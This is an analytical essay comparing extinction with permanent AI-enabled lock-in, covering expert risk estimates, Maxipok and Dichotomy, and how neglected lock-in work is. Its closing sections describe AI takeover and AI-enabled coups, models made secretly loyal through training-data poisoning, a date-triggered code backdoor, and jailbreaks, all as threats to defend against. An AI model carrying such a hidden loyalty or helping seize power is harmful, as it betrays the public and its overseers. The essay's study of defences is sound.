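*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects recent estimates from people who work on AI. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gives a more than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50% without stating a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because their stated periods and conditions differ.

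We can sometimes convert an estimate from one period to another. If Ord's 10% for AI came from a constant yearly risk, the risk from 2020 to 2100 would be about 8%, so the extra twenty years explain little of the gap between his estimate and the tournament's. But a constant risk is a poor assumption for AI. A 10% risk in every decade would add up to about 65% over a century, whereas if most of the danger came when AI first surpassed humans, the risk over the century might be barely more than 10%. The 2026 panel's answers are closer to this early peak than to a constant risk. With rapid progress, the median expert gave 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, which puts half the risk in the first third of the period.

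Estimates that assume a particular kind of AI progress also need careful matching. The panel gave 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, so someone who considers the two equally likely, and rules out anything in between, would get 6%. Clare's 1.25% estimate, which assumes that the technology for entrenchment exists, is a better comparison for the panel's 10% than his 0.3% estimate.

### What panels have asked about lock-in

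No panel seems to have published a probability for lock-in, or for permanent dystopia, as a separate event. The closest question is probably the one from AI Impacts, because "permanent and severe disempowerment" would cover an AI takeover that left people alive. Whether the phrase would cover a human dictatorship is less clear. A dictator's subjects would have no power, but the human species would still control its own affairs, at least through the dictator.

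Saeri and colleagues gave their experts "lock-in" as one example of catastrophic harm. The full five-level scale, which MIT FutureTech hosts with the study's results, lists "Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover" one level below catastrophic. The scale therefore distinguishes between seizing power and keeping it. But experts divided 100 points among the levels for each risk as a whole, across ten kinds of harm, so their answers contain no separate figure for lock-in.

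The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel about democracies turning authoritarian. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, at least two of the other eight would join them by 2040. This helps estimate how often leaders might get the chance to entrench themselves, but it isn't a forecast of lock-in, because a country that turned authoritarian in 2039 could be a democracy again by 2050.

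### Counting each future once

An AI takeover can cause extinction or lock-in, and a war can help a dictator take over what remains. Adding up the chances of takeover, war, extinction and lock-in therefore counts many futures more than once. To avoid this, an estimator can pick a date, such as 2100, and sort every possible future into exactly one class:

- extinction, if no humans are left;
- AI-led lock-in, if humans survive but AI systems with unintended goals have control that they are extremely unlikely ever to lose;
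- human-led lock-in, if a person, group or state has used obedient AI to entrench itself to the same degree;
- neither, for everything else.

An AI that kills everyone and builds its own lasting society counts as extinction here, since surveys usually count human deaths. Gradual disempowerment counts as AI-led lock-in if people can no longer take back control. "Neither" includes some bad outcomes, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Anyone who thinks such a collapse is likely should give it its own category.

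The table below applies these classes to invented figures. Each row is a route that excludes the others.

| Route | Extinction | AI-led lock-in | Human-led lock-in | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 4% | 5% | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Great war or pandemic | 2% | 0% | 1% | 7% | 10% |
| Anything else | 0% | 0% | 3% | 77% | 80% |
| Total | 6% | 5% | 4% | 85% | 100% |

The chance of ending up in one of the first three classes is 15%. Adding 10% for takeover, 10% for war or pandemic and 9% for both kinds of lock-in gives 29%, but that sum counts six points twice, five for AI-led lock-in and one for a dictatorship that follows a war. It also includes eight points for disasters that end in neither extinction nor lock-in.

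Nobody could fill in this table from published figures. The AI researchers' 10%, for example, combines AI-caused extinction with AI-led lock-in. Subtracting the tournament experts' 3% for extinction would not give a reliable figure for AI-led lock-in, because the two groups answered at different times and the researchers' question had no deadline. The remaining 7% might come entirely from those differences. To fill it in, a panel would have to ask the same people about every class and check that their answers added up to 100%.

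### How alignment changes the odds of a dictatorship

Even risk categories that don't overlap are not independent, because the reliable AI that prevents an AI takeover could also serve a dictator. 80,000 Hours says that even if alignment is solved, a company or country with a six-month lead in AI might turn it into the equivalent of a six-year lead.

Suppose AGI arrives this century. If alignment fails, we give AI systems a 40% chance of taking over, and they kill everyone in half of those cases. In most of the cases where they don't take over, developers notice the failure in time. A would-be dictator has little chance of locking in her rule if alignment fails, because she cannot trust her AI systems. If alignment succeeds, AI systems don't take over, but she has a 10% chance of locking in her rule. Other causes add a 1% chance of extinction whether or not alignment succeeds.

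| | If alignment fails | If alignment succeeds | Overall, if success is 50% likely | Overall, if success is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 21% | 1% | 11% | 5% |
| AI-led lock-in | 20% | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| Human-led lock-in | 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Neither | 58% | 89% | 73.5% | 82.8% |

When the chance of successful alignment rises from 50% to 80%, human-led lock-in goes from the least likely of the three bad outcomes to the most likely. Alignment work is still clearly worthwhile on these numbers, since the combined chance of the three outcomes falls from 26.5% to 17.2%. But looking only at takeover would overstate the benefit, because the combined chance of extinction and AI-led lock-in falls by 12 percentage points while the chance of human-led lock-in rises by 2.7.

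Part of the increase would occur even if obedient AI gave dictators no advantage, because preventing AI takeovers leaves more futures in which humans are in charge, and some of those will have dictators. If the chance of human-led lock-in were 10% in every future without extinction or AI-led lock-in, whether or not alignment had succeeded, the overall chance would still rise from 7.9% to 9.1%, an increase of 1.2 points instead of 2.7. The 2.7-point increase in the table depends on the assumption that dictators need AI they can trust, and effective limits on who controls that AI would make the increase smaller.

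Whether a low chance of AI takeover means a higher chance of human-led lock-in depends on why takeover is unlikely. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and neither kind of lock-in can happen without it. With alignment 50% likely to succeed, AI-led lock-in then falls from 10% to 5%, and human-led lock-in from 5.5% to 2.75%. The superforecasters' low figures for AI partly reflect doubt that AGI will arrive, since they more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed it would. A reader who adopts their 0.38% because she doubts that AGI is coming should also lower her estimate of digital lock-in, but one who adopts it because she expects alignment to be easy should probably raise hers.

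80,000 Hours warns that totalitarians could capture the institutions that work on other threats, so this work can also affect the risk of lock-in. Suppose, using the earlier table of routes, that a treaty cut the chance of extinction from war or pandemics from 2% to 1% but raised the chance of human-led lock-in from 4% to 5%. The total for the three bad classes would still be 15%, but people who tracked only war and pandemics would think the treaty had reduced the overall risk.

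## How bad lock-in would be compared with extinction

A treaty that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by the same amount is worth signing only if extinction is the worse outcome.

Maxipok is Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Anyone who follows it worries about a permanent dictatorship as much as about extinction if the dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe, and ignores it otherwise. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* explains that such a catastrophe makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would. The rule is therefore a safe shortcut only if few futures fall between that level and a very good one.

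### All-or-nothing futures

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. The future could contain vastly more people than the present, so a total utilitarian should care far more about whether that future happens than about whether it arrives a little sooner. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should come before everything else.

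In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) agreed that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously, but noted that Bostrom's argument does not by itself favour reducing existential risk over other ways of affecting that potential. One other way is a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is given that no existential catastrophe occurs. It affects the same vast number of people. If it makes all their lives 1% better, a total utilitarian should value it as much as a 1% increase in the chance that they live at all. Such a change has to be "sticky", as *Past and future trajectory changes* puts it, or its effects will fade before most of those people are born.

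*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, calls the missing premise Dichotomy. It holds that likely futures fall into two clusters, one with almost no value and one with very high value, and that nothing we do can move the future outside them. If futures within each cluster also differ very little in value, the only useful thing we can do is shift probability from the bad cluster to the good one.

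The clusters would have to be very tight. Even if surviving futures ranged only from 98% to 100% as good as the best, raising their average from 98.5% to 99.5% would do about as much good as cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

### The formula and the world government

*Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two ways in which an action can improve the future:

ΔEVₓ = (Pₓ − P_b) K_b + Pₓ (Kₓ − K_b)

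- ΔEVₓ is how much action x raises the expected value of the future above the baseline.
- The baseline, b, is what happens if people waste the time or money they could have spent on x.
- Pₓ and P_b are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe with the action and at the baseline.
- Kₓ and K_b are the expected values of the future in those two cases, assuming that no existential catastrophe occurs.

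The term (Pₓ − P_b) K_b is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The term Pₓ (Kₓ − K_b) is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better if catastrophe does not occur. Someone who follows Maxipok considers only existential impact.

In the Strong World Government example, the risk of extinction falls from 1% to zero, but the future loses 5% of its value. If K_b is 1 and we ignore other risks, P rises from 0.99 to 1, so existential impact is +0.01. K falls from 1 to 0.95, so trajectory impact is −0.05. Overall, the world government makes the future worse by 0.04, even though someone following Maxipok would choose it.

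The result depends on how long the loss lasts. If the authoritarian order had only a one in five chance of being permanent, and its effects otherwise soon faded, the expected loss would be 1% and the two terms would cancel. Someone who thinks that only extinction has lasting effects would therefore choose the world government without needing Dichotomy.

This conclusion also depends on the danger ending after this century. If terrorists would otherwise pose the same 1% risk in each of the next six centuries, the chance of surviving all six would be 0.99⁶, or about 94.1%. A government that removed the danger throughout would then be worth the 5% loss.

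### Would societies converge on what is good?

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to the way gravity pulls in an object that comes close enough to a planet. Similarly, a society good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible might go on to achieve 90%.

If future people are immensely rich and most of them care even slightly about morality, they might spend nearly all of their resources on moral aims. For example, suppose a woman gets ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x dollars on herself, and 0.001 units from every dollar she spends on doing good. Another dollar on herself brings 1/x units, which is more than 0.001 only until she has spent $1,000. With a million dollars, she would spend 99.9% of it on doing good, even though she cares very little about doing good.

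Some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible. A person who wants to be the richest will stop accumulating wealth once she has overtaken everyone, but a group of people who all want this will never stop. People can also spend generously on mistaken moral views. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of building endless temples to a favourite god.

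A commenter on the EA Forum version of *Against Maxipok* replies that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than some particular thing they already believe in, should pool their evidence and end up with similar moral beliefs. This would favour convergence whatever the truth about morality is. But it requires people to start with similar enough assumptions and keep listening to each other, and an immortal dictator has no need to listen to anyone. She could learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments because she suspects they would change her mind. Convergence is therefore least plausible in the futures that matter most to this comparison.

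### A ceiling on value

Dichotomy might also be true because a near-best future is easy to reach. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a common-sense utopia in which 100 billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives on a restored Earth or beyond it. Most of us would not trade this society for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If value has a ceiling and this society is near it, most civilisations that survive and do reasonably well may be about equally good.

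We can write such a view as V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ), where each v is one person's lifetime wellbeing and f rises towards a limit. If f is the function tanh, a total wellbeing of 2 has a value of 0.964, and no amount of further wellbeing can raise the value above 1. This limit also means we don't have to risk everything for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

The ceiling on value cannot be too high, because most surviving civilisations would then fall far short of it, or too low, because the world would then have nearly reached it already and have little to gain from a long future. People who believe in a ceiling must also accept that how much a new life adds depends on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt or live on distant planets. If the universe already contains a great deal of wellbeing, anything humans do changes the total only slightly, and over such a small change, value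 rises almost in proportion to wellbeing. In practice, people who believe in a ceiling should then act much like people who don't.

This defence of Dichotomy has an even larger problem with bad futures, because badness doesn't seem to have a limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so a civilisation that filled them all with suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the common-sense utopia is good. On this view, human survival is bad in expectation if the chance of such a future is above one in 10²². Somebody who accepted that would have reason to hope for extinction, so the view doesn't support Maxipok.

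### How much better the best could be

Even without convergence or a ceiling, Dichotomy would be true if the best uses of resources were so good that everything else was almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer that generates as much pleasure as possible from each joule of energy. A civilisation that built anything else would produce perhaps a thousandth as much value.

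To judge how much value a future civilisation will produce, we should compare the best uses of matter with the ones that future people are likely to choose. Nearly every possible arrangement of matter may be worthless, but nearly every arrangement also fails to be a working car, and General Motors can still make cars. So the rarity of valuable arrangements doesn't show that a future civilisation will probably produce very little of value.

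The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our perception of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may too.

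Another test is to choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble. The gamble has a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise gives you ten years that are neither good nor bad. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times as good as your best moments, the gamble would have the higher expected value, but the guarantee seems at least as attractive. This is weak evidence, since we may be unable to imagine such experiences. We did not evolve to be happy, and other beings might be capable of far more happiness. *Beyond Existential Risk* leaves the question open, which seems right.

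### Divided stars and divided opinions

If different groups end up owning different parts of space, the future can have an intermediate value even if valorium is real. Suppose people who pursue the best uses of resources own 30% of the star systems and everyone else produces almost nothing of value. The future is then 30% as good as it could have been. An event that raised their share to 31% would permanently improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

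The commenter on *Against Maxipok* who argued for moral convergence replies that dividing space among a very large number of groups might support Dichotomy. If 1,000 equal groups each had an independent 20% chance of pursuing the best uses, the overall value would almost always be between 16% and 24% of the maximum. All surviving futures would then be about equally good, and the main priority would be surviving until the division. The reply works only if the groups are independent. If they all inherit their values from a few countries on Earth, anything that changes those countries' values before the division will also change the average.

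Moral uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. If you are unsure whether value has a ceiling and whether valorium exists, then on some of the theories you take seriously, futures fall into two clusters, and on others they are spread out. Averaging over these theories fills in the gap between the clusters.

A defender of Dichotomy can reply that some theories should count for more because they imply much higher stakes. But suppose you are 90% confident that the best uses of resources are ten times as good as ordinary ones, 9% confident that they are 1,000 times as good, and 0.9% confident that they are 100,000 times as good. Multiplying each ratio by its probability gives 9, 90 and 900. If you continue the series, each less plausible theory contributes ten times as much as the one before, so the expected ratio has no finite value. You can avoid this only by limiting the weight of high-stakes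 theories, which also weakens the defender's reply.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

These objections defeat the claim that nothing but existential risk matters for the long-term future. Bostrom's claim was weaker, since he described Maxipok as at best a rule of thumb. As another commenter on *Against Maxipok* points out, one counterexample cannot refute a rule of thumb. We should ask how often Maxipok leads to good decisions compared with other rules.

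Maxipok does well on this test in some respects. Extinction cannot be reversed, but if civilisation survives and stays free, later and wiser people can repair most of our mistakes. Governments that disagree about almost everything could still agree not to end the world, though they would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

The same commenter suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that move us away from the best outcomes leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. Such lock-ins are existential catastrophes, so people who follow Maxipok already try to prevent them. The world government, which loses only 5%, would be an exception. Nobody has shown how common such exceptions are, but the weaker form is probably the best defence of Maxipok. It also makes preventing severe lock-in a central part of reducing existential risk.

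MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If survival is otherwise likely, changing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would have about the same effect. But the commenter fairly objects that MacAskill and Assadi do not show that people who adopted this broader aim would make better decisions.

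### Better futures

MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays (2025) are about how good the future will be if civilisation survives. They include *Persistent Path-Dependence* and *No Easy Eutopia*. The second, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, disputes the idea that a near-best future is easy to reach.

If a near-best future is hard to reach even when civilisation survives, there may be more to gain from improving the future than from ensuring survival. Suppose civilisation has a 90% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and, if it does, we expect it to achieve 30% of its potential. The expected value is then 27% of the best possible future. Eliminating existential risk would raise this to 30%, a gain of 3 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 90%, a gain of 63 points, which is 21 times as large.

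This comparison covers only scale, and perfecting the future may be far harder than protecting it. But even raising the 30% to 33% would add 2.7 points, almost as much as eliminating existential risk.

If surviving civilisations typically achieved only 1% of what they could, most of their futures would count as existential catastrophes, because they would have permanently lost nearly all of their potential. People who follow Maxipok would then have to work on values and institutions, and would have little left to dispute with MacAskill. Much of the disagreement depends on how much potential a society must lose before the loss counts as drastic.

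### Futures worse than nothing

The formula above sets the value of every existential catastrophe at zero. That is a reasonable figure for extinction if no other civilisation replaces ours, but a permanent dictatorship full of misery could be worse than nothing. To allow for this, let Dₓ and D_b be the expected values of the future if a catastrophe does occur, with the action and at the baseline. The formula becomes:

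ΔEVₓ = (Pₓ − P_b)(K_b − D_b) + Pₓ (Kₓ − K_b) + (1 − Pₓ)(Dₓ − D_b)

The new last term is the benefit of making catastrophes less bad without making them less likely. Suppose there is a 9% chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 1% chance of a dystopia worth −5, on a scale where a good future is worth 1. The average catastrophe is then worth −0.5. Making the dystopia milder, so that it is worth −2, raises that average to −0.2. The gain is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03, the same as from cutting the chance of extinction by three percentage points, but the original formula would count it as zero.

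The commenter on *Against Maxipok* who argued for moral convergence also doubts that a future could contain so much misery, on the grounds that few people will go on living lives worse than death if they can end them. The commenter's one exception is suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat. The argument is much less reassuring about lock-in than about free societies, because a ruler who controls every machine could prevent her subjects from dying and could restore digital subjects from copies.

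### The same futures under different moral views

How bad lock-in would be compared with extinction depends on whose lives count and how much weight suffering gets. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive now and that a trillion more will live if civilisation survives. In a good future, each of the trillion lives contains 11 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. In a mediocre lock-in, such as a dull and unequal order that nobody can reform, each contains 8 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. In a lasting dystopia, each contains 2 units of happiness and 7 of suffering. People alive now have half of their lives left and spend that half in whichever future occurs. Extinction is painless, and nobody lives afterwards.

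The table gives the value of each outcome in trillions of units. Except in the two person-affecting columns, the figures leave out people alive now, who would be less than 1% of the total.

| Outcome | Total utilitarian | Person-affecting: only people alive now | Person-affecting: also later lives that are bad overall | Suffering counts fivefold | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
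| Good future | +10 | +0.04 | +0.04 | +6 | −1 |
| Mediocre lock-in | +6 | +0.024 | +0.024 | −2 | −2 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting dystopia | −5 | −0.02 | −5.02 | −33 | −7 |

On the total utilitarian view, extinction loses 10 trillion units compared with the good future, the dystopia loses 15 trillion and the mediocre lock-in loses 4 trillion. Preventing a 1% chance of the dystopia is therefore worth as much as preventing a 1.5% chance of extinction. The mediocre lock-in loses 40% as much as extinction, even though it may be too mild to count as an existential catastrophe. A repressive society in which most lives were still worth living would have positive value on this view, so some dystopias would be better than extinction.

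On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. If only people alive now count, the outcomes keep the same order, but the good future is worth a 250th as much as before. A dictatorship that lasts for ever is also no worse than one that ends after everyone alive today has died, so lock-in matters only for the harm it would do in our lifetimes. Extinction would likewise be bad because it killed 8 billion people, not because it prevented others from being born.

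Many people find it acceptable not to create a happy child but wrong to create one who will have a miserable life. The table's other person-affecting column combines this asymmetry with concern for people alive now. In that column, extinction loses 0.04 trillion units compared with a good future, while the dystopia loses more than 100 times as much. On this view, preventing cruel lock-ins is a far higher priority than preventing extinction, unless such lock-ins are far less likely than extinction.

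Mild lock-ins are harder to assess on a person-affecting view. Under a different social order, different people would meet and have children, so after a few generations, nobody living in a mediocre order would have existed in a better one. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say whom the mediocre order has harmed. A person-affecting theorist who still calls it worse has to count benefits to people who would not otherwise have existed.

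Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. If suffering counts fivefold, the mediocre lock-in is worse than extinction, even though every life in it contains four times as much happiness as suffering. If only suffering counts, painless extinction is better than even the good future. Few people would accept that conclusion, and someone who did might still refuse to cause extinction because killing people is wrong. Even a moderate version of the view implies that a society's average wellbeing is a poor guide to how bad locking it in would be. A prosperous order that permanently allowed people to mistreat animals or digital minds could be among the worst outcomes.

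Extinction also loses less if another civilisation would take our place. MacAskill's figures give a rough one-in-four chance that our region of space would stay empty without us. If any successors would be as good as we would have been, the expected loss from extinction, on a total utilitarian view, falls from 10 trillion units to about 2.5 trillion. The mediocre lock-in still loses 4 trillion, because a locked-in civilisation keeps successors out, so it would be worse than extinction. This reversal is far from certain, though, because the successors might arrive very late or be much worse than us.

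### Why survival needs something that lasts

All of these comparisons assume that a civilisation that escapes extinction now will have a long future. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think existential risk is very high have little right to assume this. His Simple Model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The world's expected value is then

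V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Suppose we reduce this century's risk, *r*, by a fraction *f*, without changing later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If a century of human life is worth *v*, surviving this one is worth *v/r*, which counts this century and everything we can expect afterwards. The reduction is therefore worth *fr* × *v/r* = *fv*. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%, because a higher risk gives us more to prevent but leaves less of a future to save, and the two effects cancel.

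Even under more optimistic assumptions, reducing a high risk has only modest value. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half a century at today's value. The same cut in a 0.2% risk is worth fifty centuries. Cutting the risk by 10% in *every* century is worth only five ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20%. In these cases, the higher we think the risk is, the less valuable it is to reduce it.

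The exception is what Thorstad calls the time of perils, in which risk is high for a few centuries and then falls permanently to a low level, *r*ₗ. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% if risk is 20% per century during the perils.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
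| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

If someone has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, and a long life ahead if she survives, she should do nearly anything to improve her odds. If she faces the same daily chance for a year, she will almost certainly die, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support such a large drop. He also objects to Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety, on the grounds that new technology causes more of the danger than consumption does. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but it is unlikely to stop a superintelligent AI that has already conquered Earth. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024)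 argues that correcting three common errors lowers the value of reducing existential risk still further.

The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that a constant risk is the wrong model for some dangers. Nuclear weapons threaten us for as long as they exist, whereas superintelligent AI may be a danger we face once, because it either kills us as we build it or poses much less risk afterwards. We also don't know what the long-run risk is, and the post suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure our survival permanently. In the most favourable case in the table, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 160*v*, so even a 5% chance of being in that case adds 8*v* to the expected value. The 5% is a guess, as the post's author admits to a commenter who asks why it isn't 0.5%. But Thorstad's conclusion holds in full only if we are extremely confident that lasting safety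 is impossible.

The risk could stay low if a well-meaning AI system gained a permanent advantage over all competitors and used it to prevent other disasters. Thorstad mentions a similar possibility, in which AI puts civilisation under the control of a single entity, but he doesn't pursue it because he considers the subject too large for his paper. Such an arrangement would be a lock-in, though perhaps a good one. Other sources of safety, such as settlements scattered over many star systems, wouldn't need a ruler or fixed values, but they would still have to last. So people who value preventing extinction for the sake of a very long future can't also claim that nothing about civilisation can be made to last.

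Thorstad's model leaves out lock-in because it treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. If we add lock-in, it matters most in the most dangerous worlds. Suppose a free civilisation faces a 20% risk every century for ever, so its future is worth 4*v*, where *v* is the value of one century of that civilisation. A dictator could use AI to cut the risk to 0.1%, but life under her would be slightly worse than nothing, at −0.1*v* per century, so her rule would be worth about −100*v*. Extinction would lose the 4*v* that the free civilisation could expect, while the dictatorship would mean a loss of 104*v*, or 26 times as much. If life under her were instead half as good as in the free civilisation, her rule would be worth about 500*v*, and even a mediocre lock-in would be far better than staying free and dying out.

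## What additional work on lock-in could achieve

A permanent dictatorship could be much worse than extinction but still be the wrong problem for another person to work on, if nothing they did would make it less likely. Because hardly anyone works on it full time, there is plenty left to do, but few people have tested whether any of it helps.

### Who is working on it

In her profile of extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours, published in April 2025 and updated that December, Hadshar counts a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who are trying to stop AI from concentrating power. Even fewer do this full time. In September 2025 she knew of only one public round of grants for the problem, worth $4 million, though private funders had more to give. When Clare profiled the narrower problem of stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours in 2024, he knew of nobody who worked on that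 alone.

Many more people work on AI alignment and control, around 1,000 according to 80,000 Hours, which cites a 2025 count by Stephen McAleese of about 600 full-time technical researchers in AI safety and 500 others. 80,000 Hours puts spending on this work at no more than about $1 billion a year.

Pandemics and climate change receive far more money, but the totals depend on what we include. The table lists the figures 80,000 Hours gives in these profiles and its career guide.

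| | Narrow count | Wider count | Widest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | $4 million in public grants (September 2025) | $10–100 million a year on protecting democracy | Almost $1.2 trillion in NATO military spending (2023) |
| Worst-case pandemics | Probably under $100 million a year on the most effective measures | $1–10 billion a year, weighting spending by relevance | About $130 billion on all disease outbreaks (2024) |
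| Climate change | $6–10 billion a year from philanthropy (2024) | About $100 billion a year from governments and grants | About $1.6 trillion in all climate finance |

Worst-case pandemics receive up to 25 times as much funding as lock-in on the narrow counts, but lock-in receives nine times as much as pandemics on the widest counts. Comparing the $4 million for lock-in with the $130 billion for disease outbreaks greatly exaggerates how neglected lock-in is, because the first figure is a narrow count and the second is a wide one.

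An extra $1 million would increase the narrow total for lock-in ($4 million) by 25%, the democracy budget by between 1% and 10%, and NATO's budget ($1.2 trillion) by less than 0.0001%. The narrow total and NATO's budget differ by a factor of 300,000, or about 11 points on 80,000 Hours' scale, so the choice of which spending to count could by itself decide how lock-in ranks.

There are good reasons to count some military spending, since a totalitarian superpower would threaten every other country and armies exist partly to stop such threats. Clare replies that hardly any of these institutions consider the most dangerous path, in which a technological breakthrough brings back large-scale conquest and makes it permanent. But if just 0.01% of NATO's spending were relevant, that would be $120 million a year, more than the highest estimate for the democracy groups. Armies can also make the problem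 worse, because a would-be dictator at home needs one.

Where we draw the boundary should matter less once we adjust solvability to match. Doubling NATO's budget would cost over a trillion dollars and might mostly buy more tanks, whereas doubling the work of a few dozen specialists might solve a noticeable share of the problem.

### Making a machine army refuse

To overthrow an elected government today, a general needs some soldiers to follow him and the rest of the army to stay in its barracks. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, because their leaders persuaded other forces not to intervene. If most of the army were AI systems, he would only need to control enough of them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss this danger in the forum post *AI-enabled coups*, and Hadshar's profile describes several ways a general could get that control.

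The army might have trained its systems to obey their commander whatever he ordered. Developers could instead train military AI to follow the law, so that it refused to take part in a coup, as human officers have sometimes refused orders they considered tyrannical. Testers could also search for loopholes in the document that specifies how a model should behave. Clare suggests legal or technical limits to stop any one person from controlling a large force of autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General have called for a treaty on such weapons by the end of 2026. If the treaty required a human to approve each attack, the general would again have to persuade people, though people who supervise automated systems tend to defer to the systems.

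There is little evidence that an AI system trained to obey the law would keep obeying it under a determined attack. Milad Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that human testers could get leading models to give forbidden answers in every case, according to 80,000 Hours. Those testers could only talk to the models, whereas the general might be able to order engineers to retrain his systems. If he already headed the government, he might change the law first. Hadshar warns that people in authority could remove safeguards that became inconvenient. A rule against coups is therefore more likely to work if someone outside the general's chain of command must approve any change to the systems.

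He might instead have an ally at the company that builds them. She could train a model to be secretly loyal to him, and the model could pass on this loyalty to later systems it helped build. Auditors could examine models for hidden loyalties before the army used them. Tighter security within the company would make it harder to tamper with training, and legal protection for whistleblowers would make it riskier for her to recruit colleagues.

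There is fairly good evidence that someone could plant a hidden loyalty. 80,000 Hours cites Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who showed that it is practical to slip malicious examples into enormous training datasets. It also describes an experiment in which tampering with the training data produced a model that wrote secure code until a certain date and faulty code afterwards. In theory, a similar method could make a model switch its political loyalties at a chosen time.

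It is less clear how often auditors would notice a secret loyalty. Hadshar thinks audits are quite tractable, but that rigorous testing could still miss one, especially if one company's AI is far more sophisticated than anyone else's. If an audit misses a secret loyalty 30% of the time, three auditors with unrelated methods would all miss it only 2.7% of the time, but three who ran the same tests would still miss it about 30% of the time. A researcher who invents a new kind of test may therefore achieve much more than one who repeats an existing audit.

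A foreign power, or a company with a large lead in hacking, could also break into many military systems at once and turn them against the government. The defence is ordinary computer security, a much larger field, so an extra person would add proportionally less, though she might get others in the field to pay more attention to this threat.

### Spreading control of advanced AI

A group could also become dominant without a coup, by growing much faster than everyone else. No country now earns more than a quarter of world output. Suppose one country with a quarter had a monopoly on advanced AI and grew by 30% a year. According to 80,000 Hours, the research group Epoch AI calculates this rate for an economy with cheap, human-level robots. If all other countries grew by 3%, the leader would have 99% of world output after about 25 years. If they also had good AI and grew by 25%, reaching 99% would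 take about 145 years.

Sharing AI would therefore not stop the leader from pulling ahead in this example, but it would give the others another 120 years to catch up or form an alliance. Hadshar suggests releasing the best systems widely when this is safe. When it isn't, developers could give access to several trusted parties, such as legislators and auditors, who would then have a better chance of detecting hidden loyalties. Contracts between governments and AI companies could ensure that neither side gained too much influence, and companies could build data centres in democracies outside the United States. She also proposes laws requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they use them.

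The evidence for these proposals is mostly indirect. Foreign rivals helped end many past tyrannies, which is a reason to keep several centres of power. But a data centre gives its host country little independence if the owner can switch it off from abroad, and access to a model is useful in a crisis only if the developer cannot withdraw it. Lawyers and engineers could work now on the practical problem of preventing such shutdowns and withdrawals.

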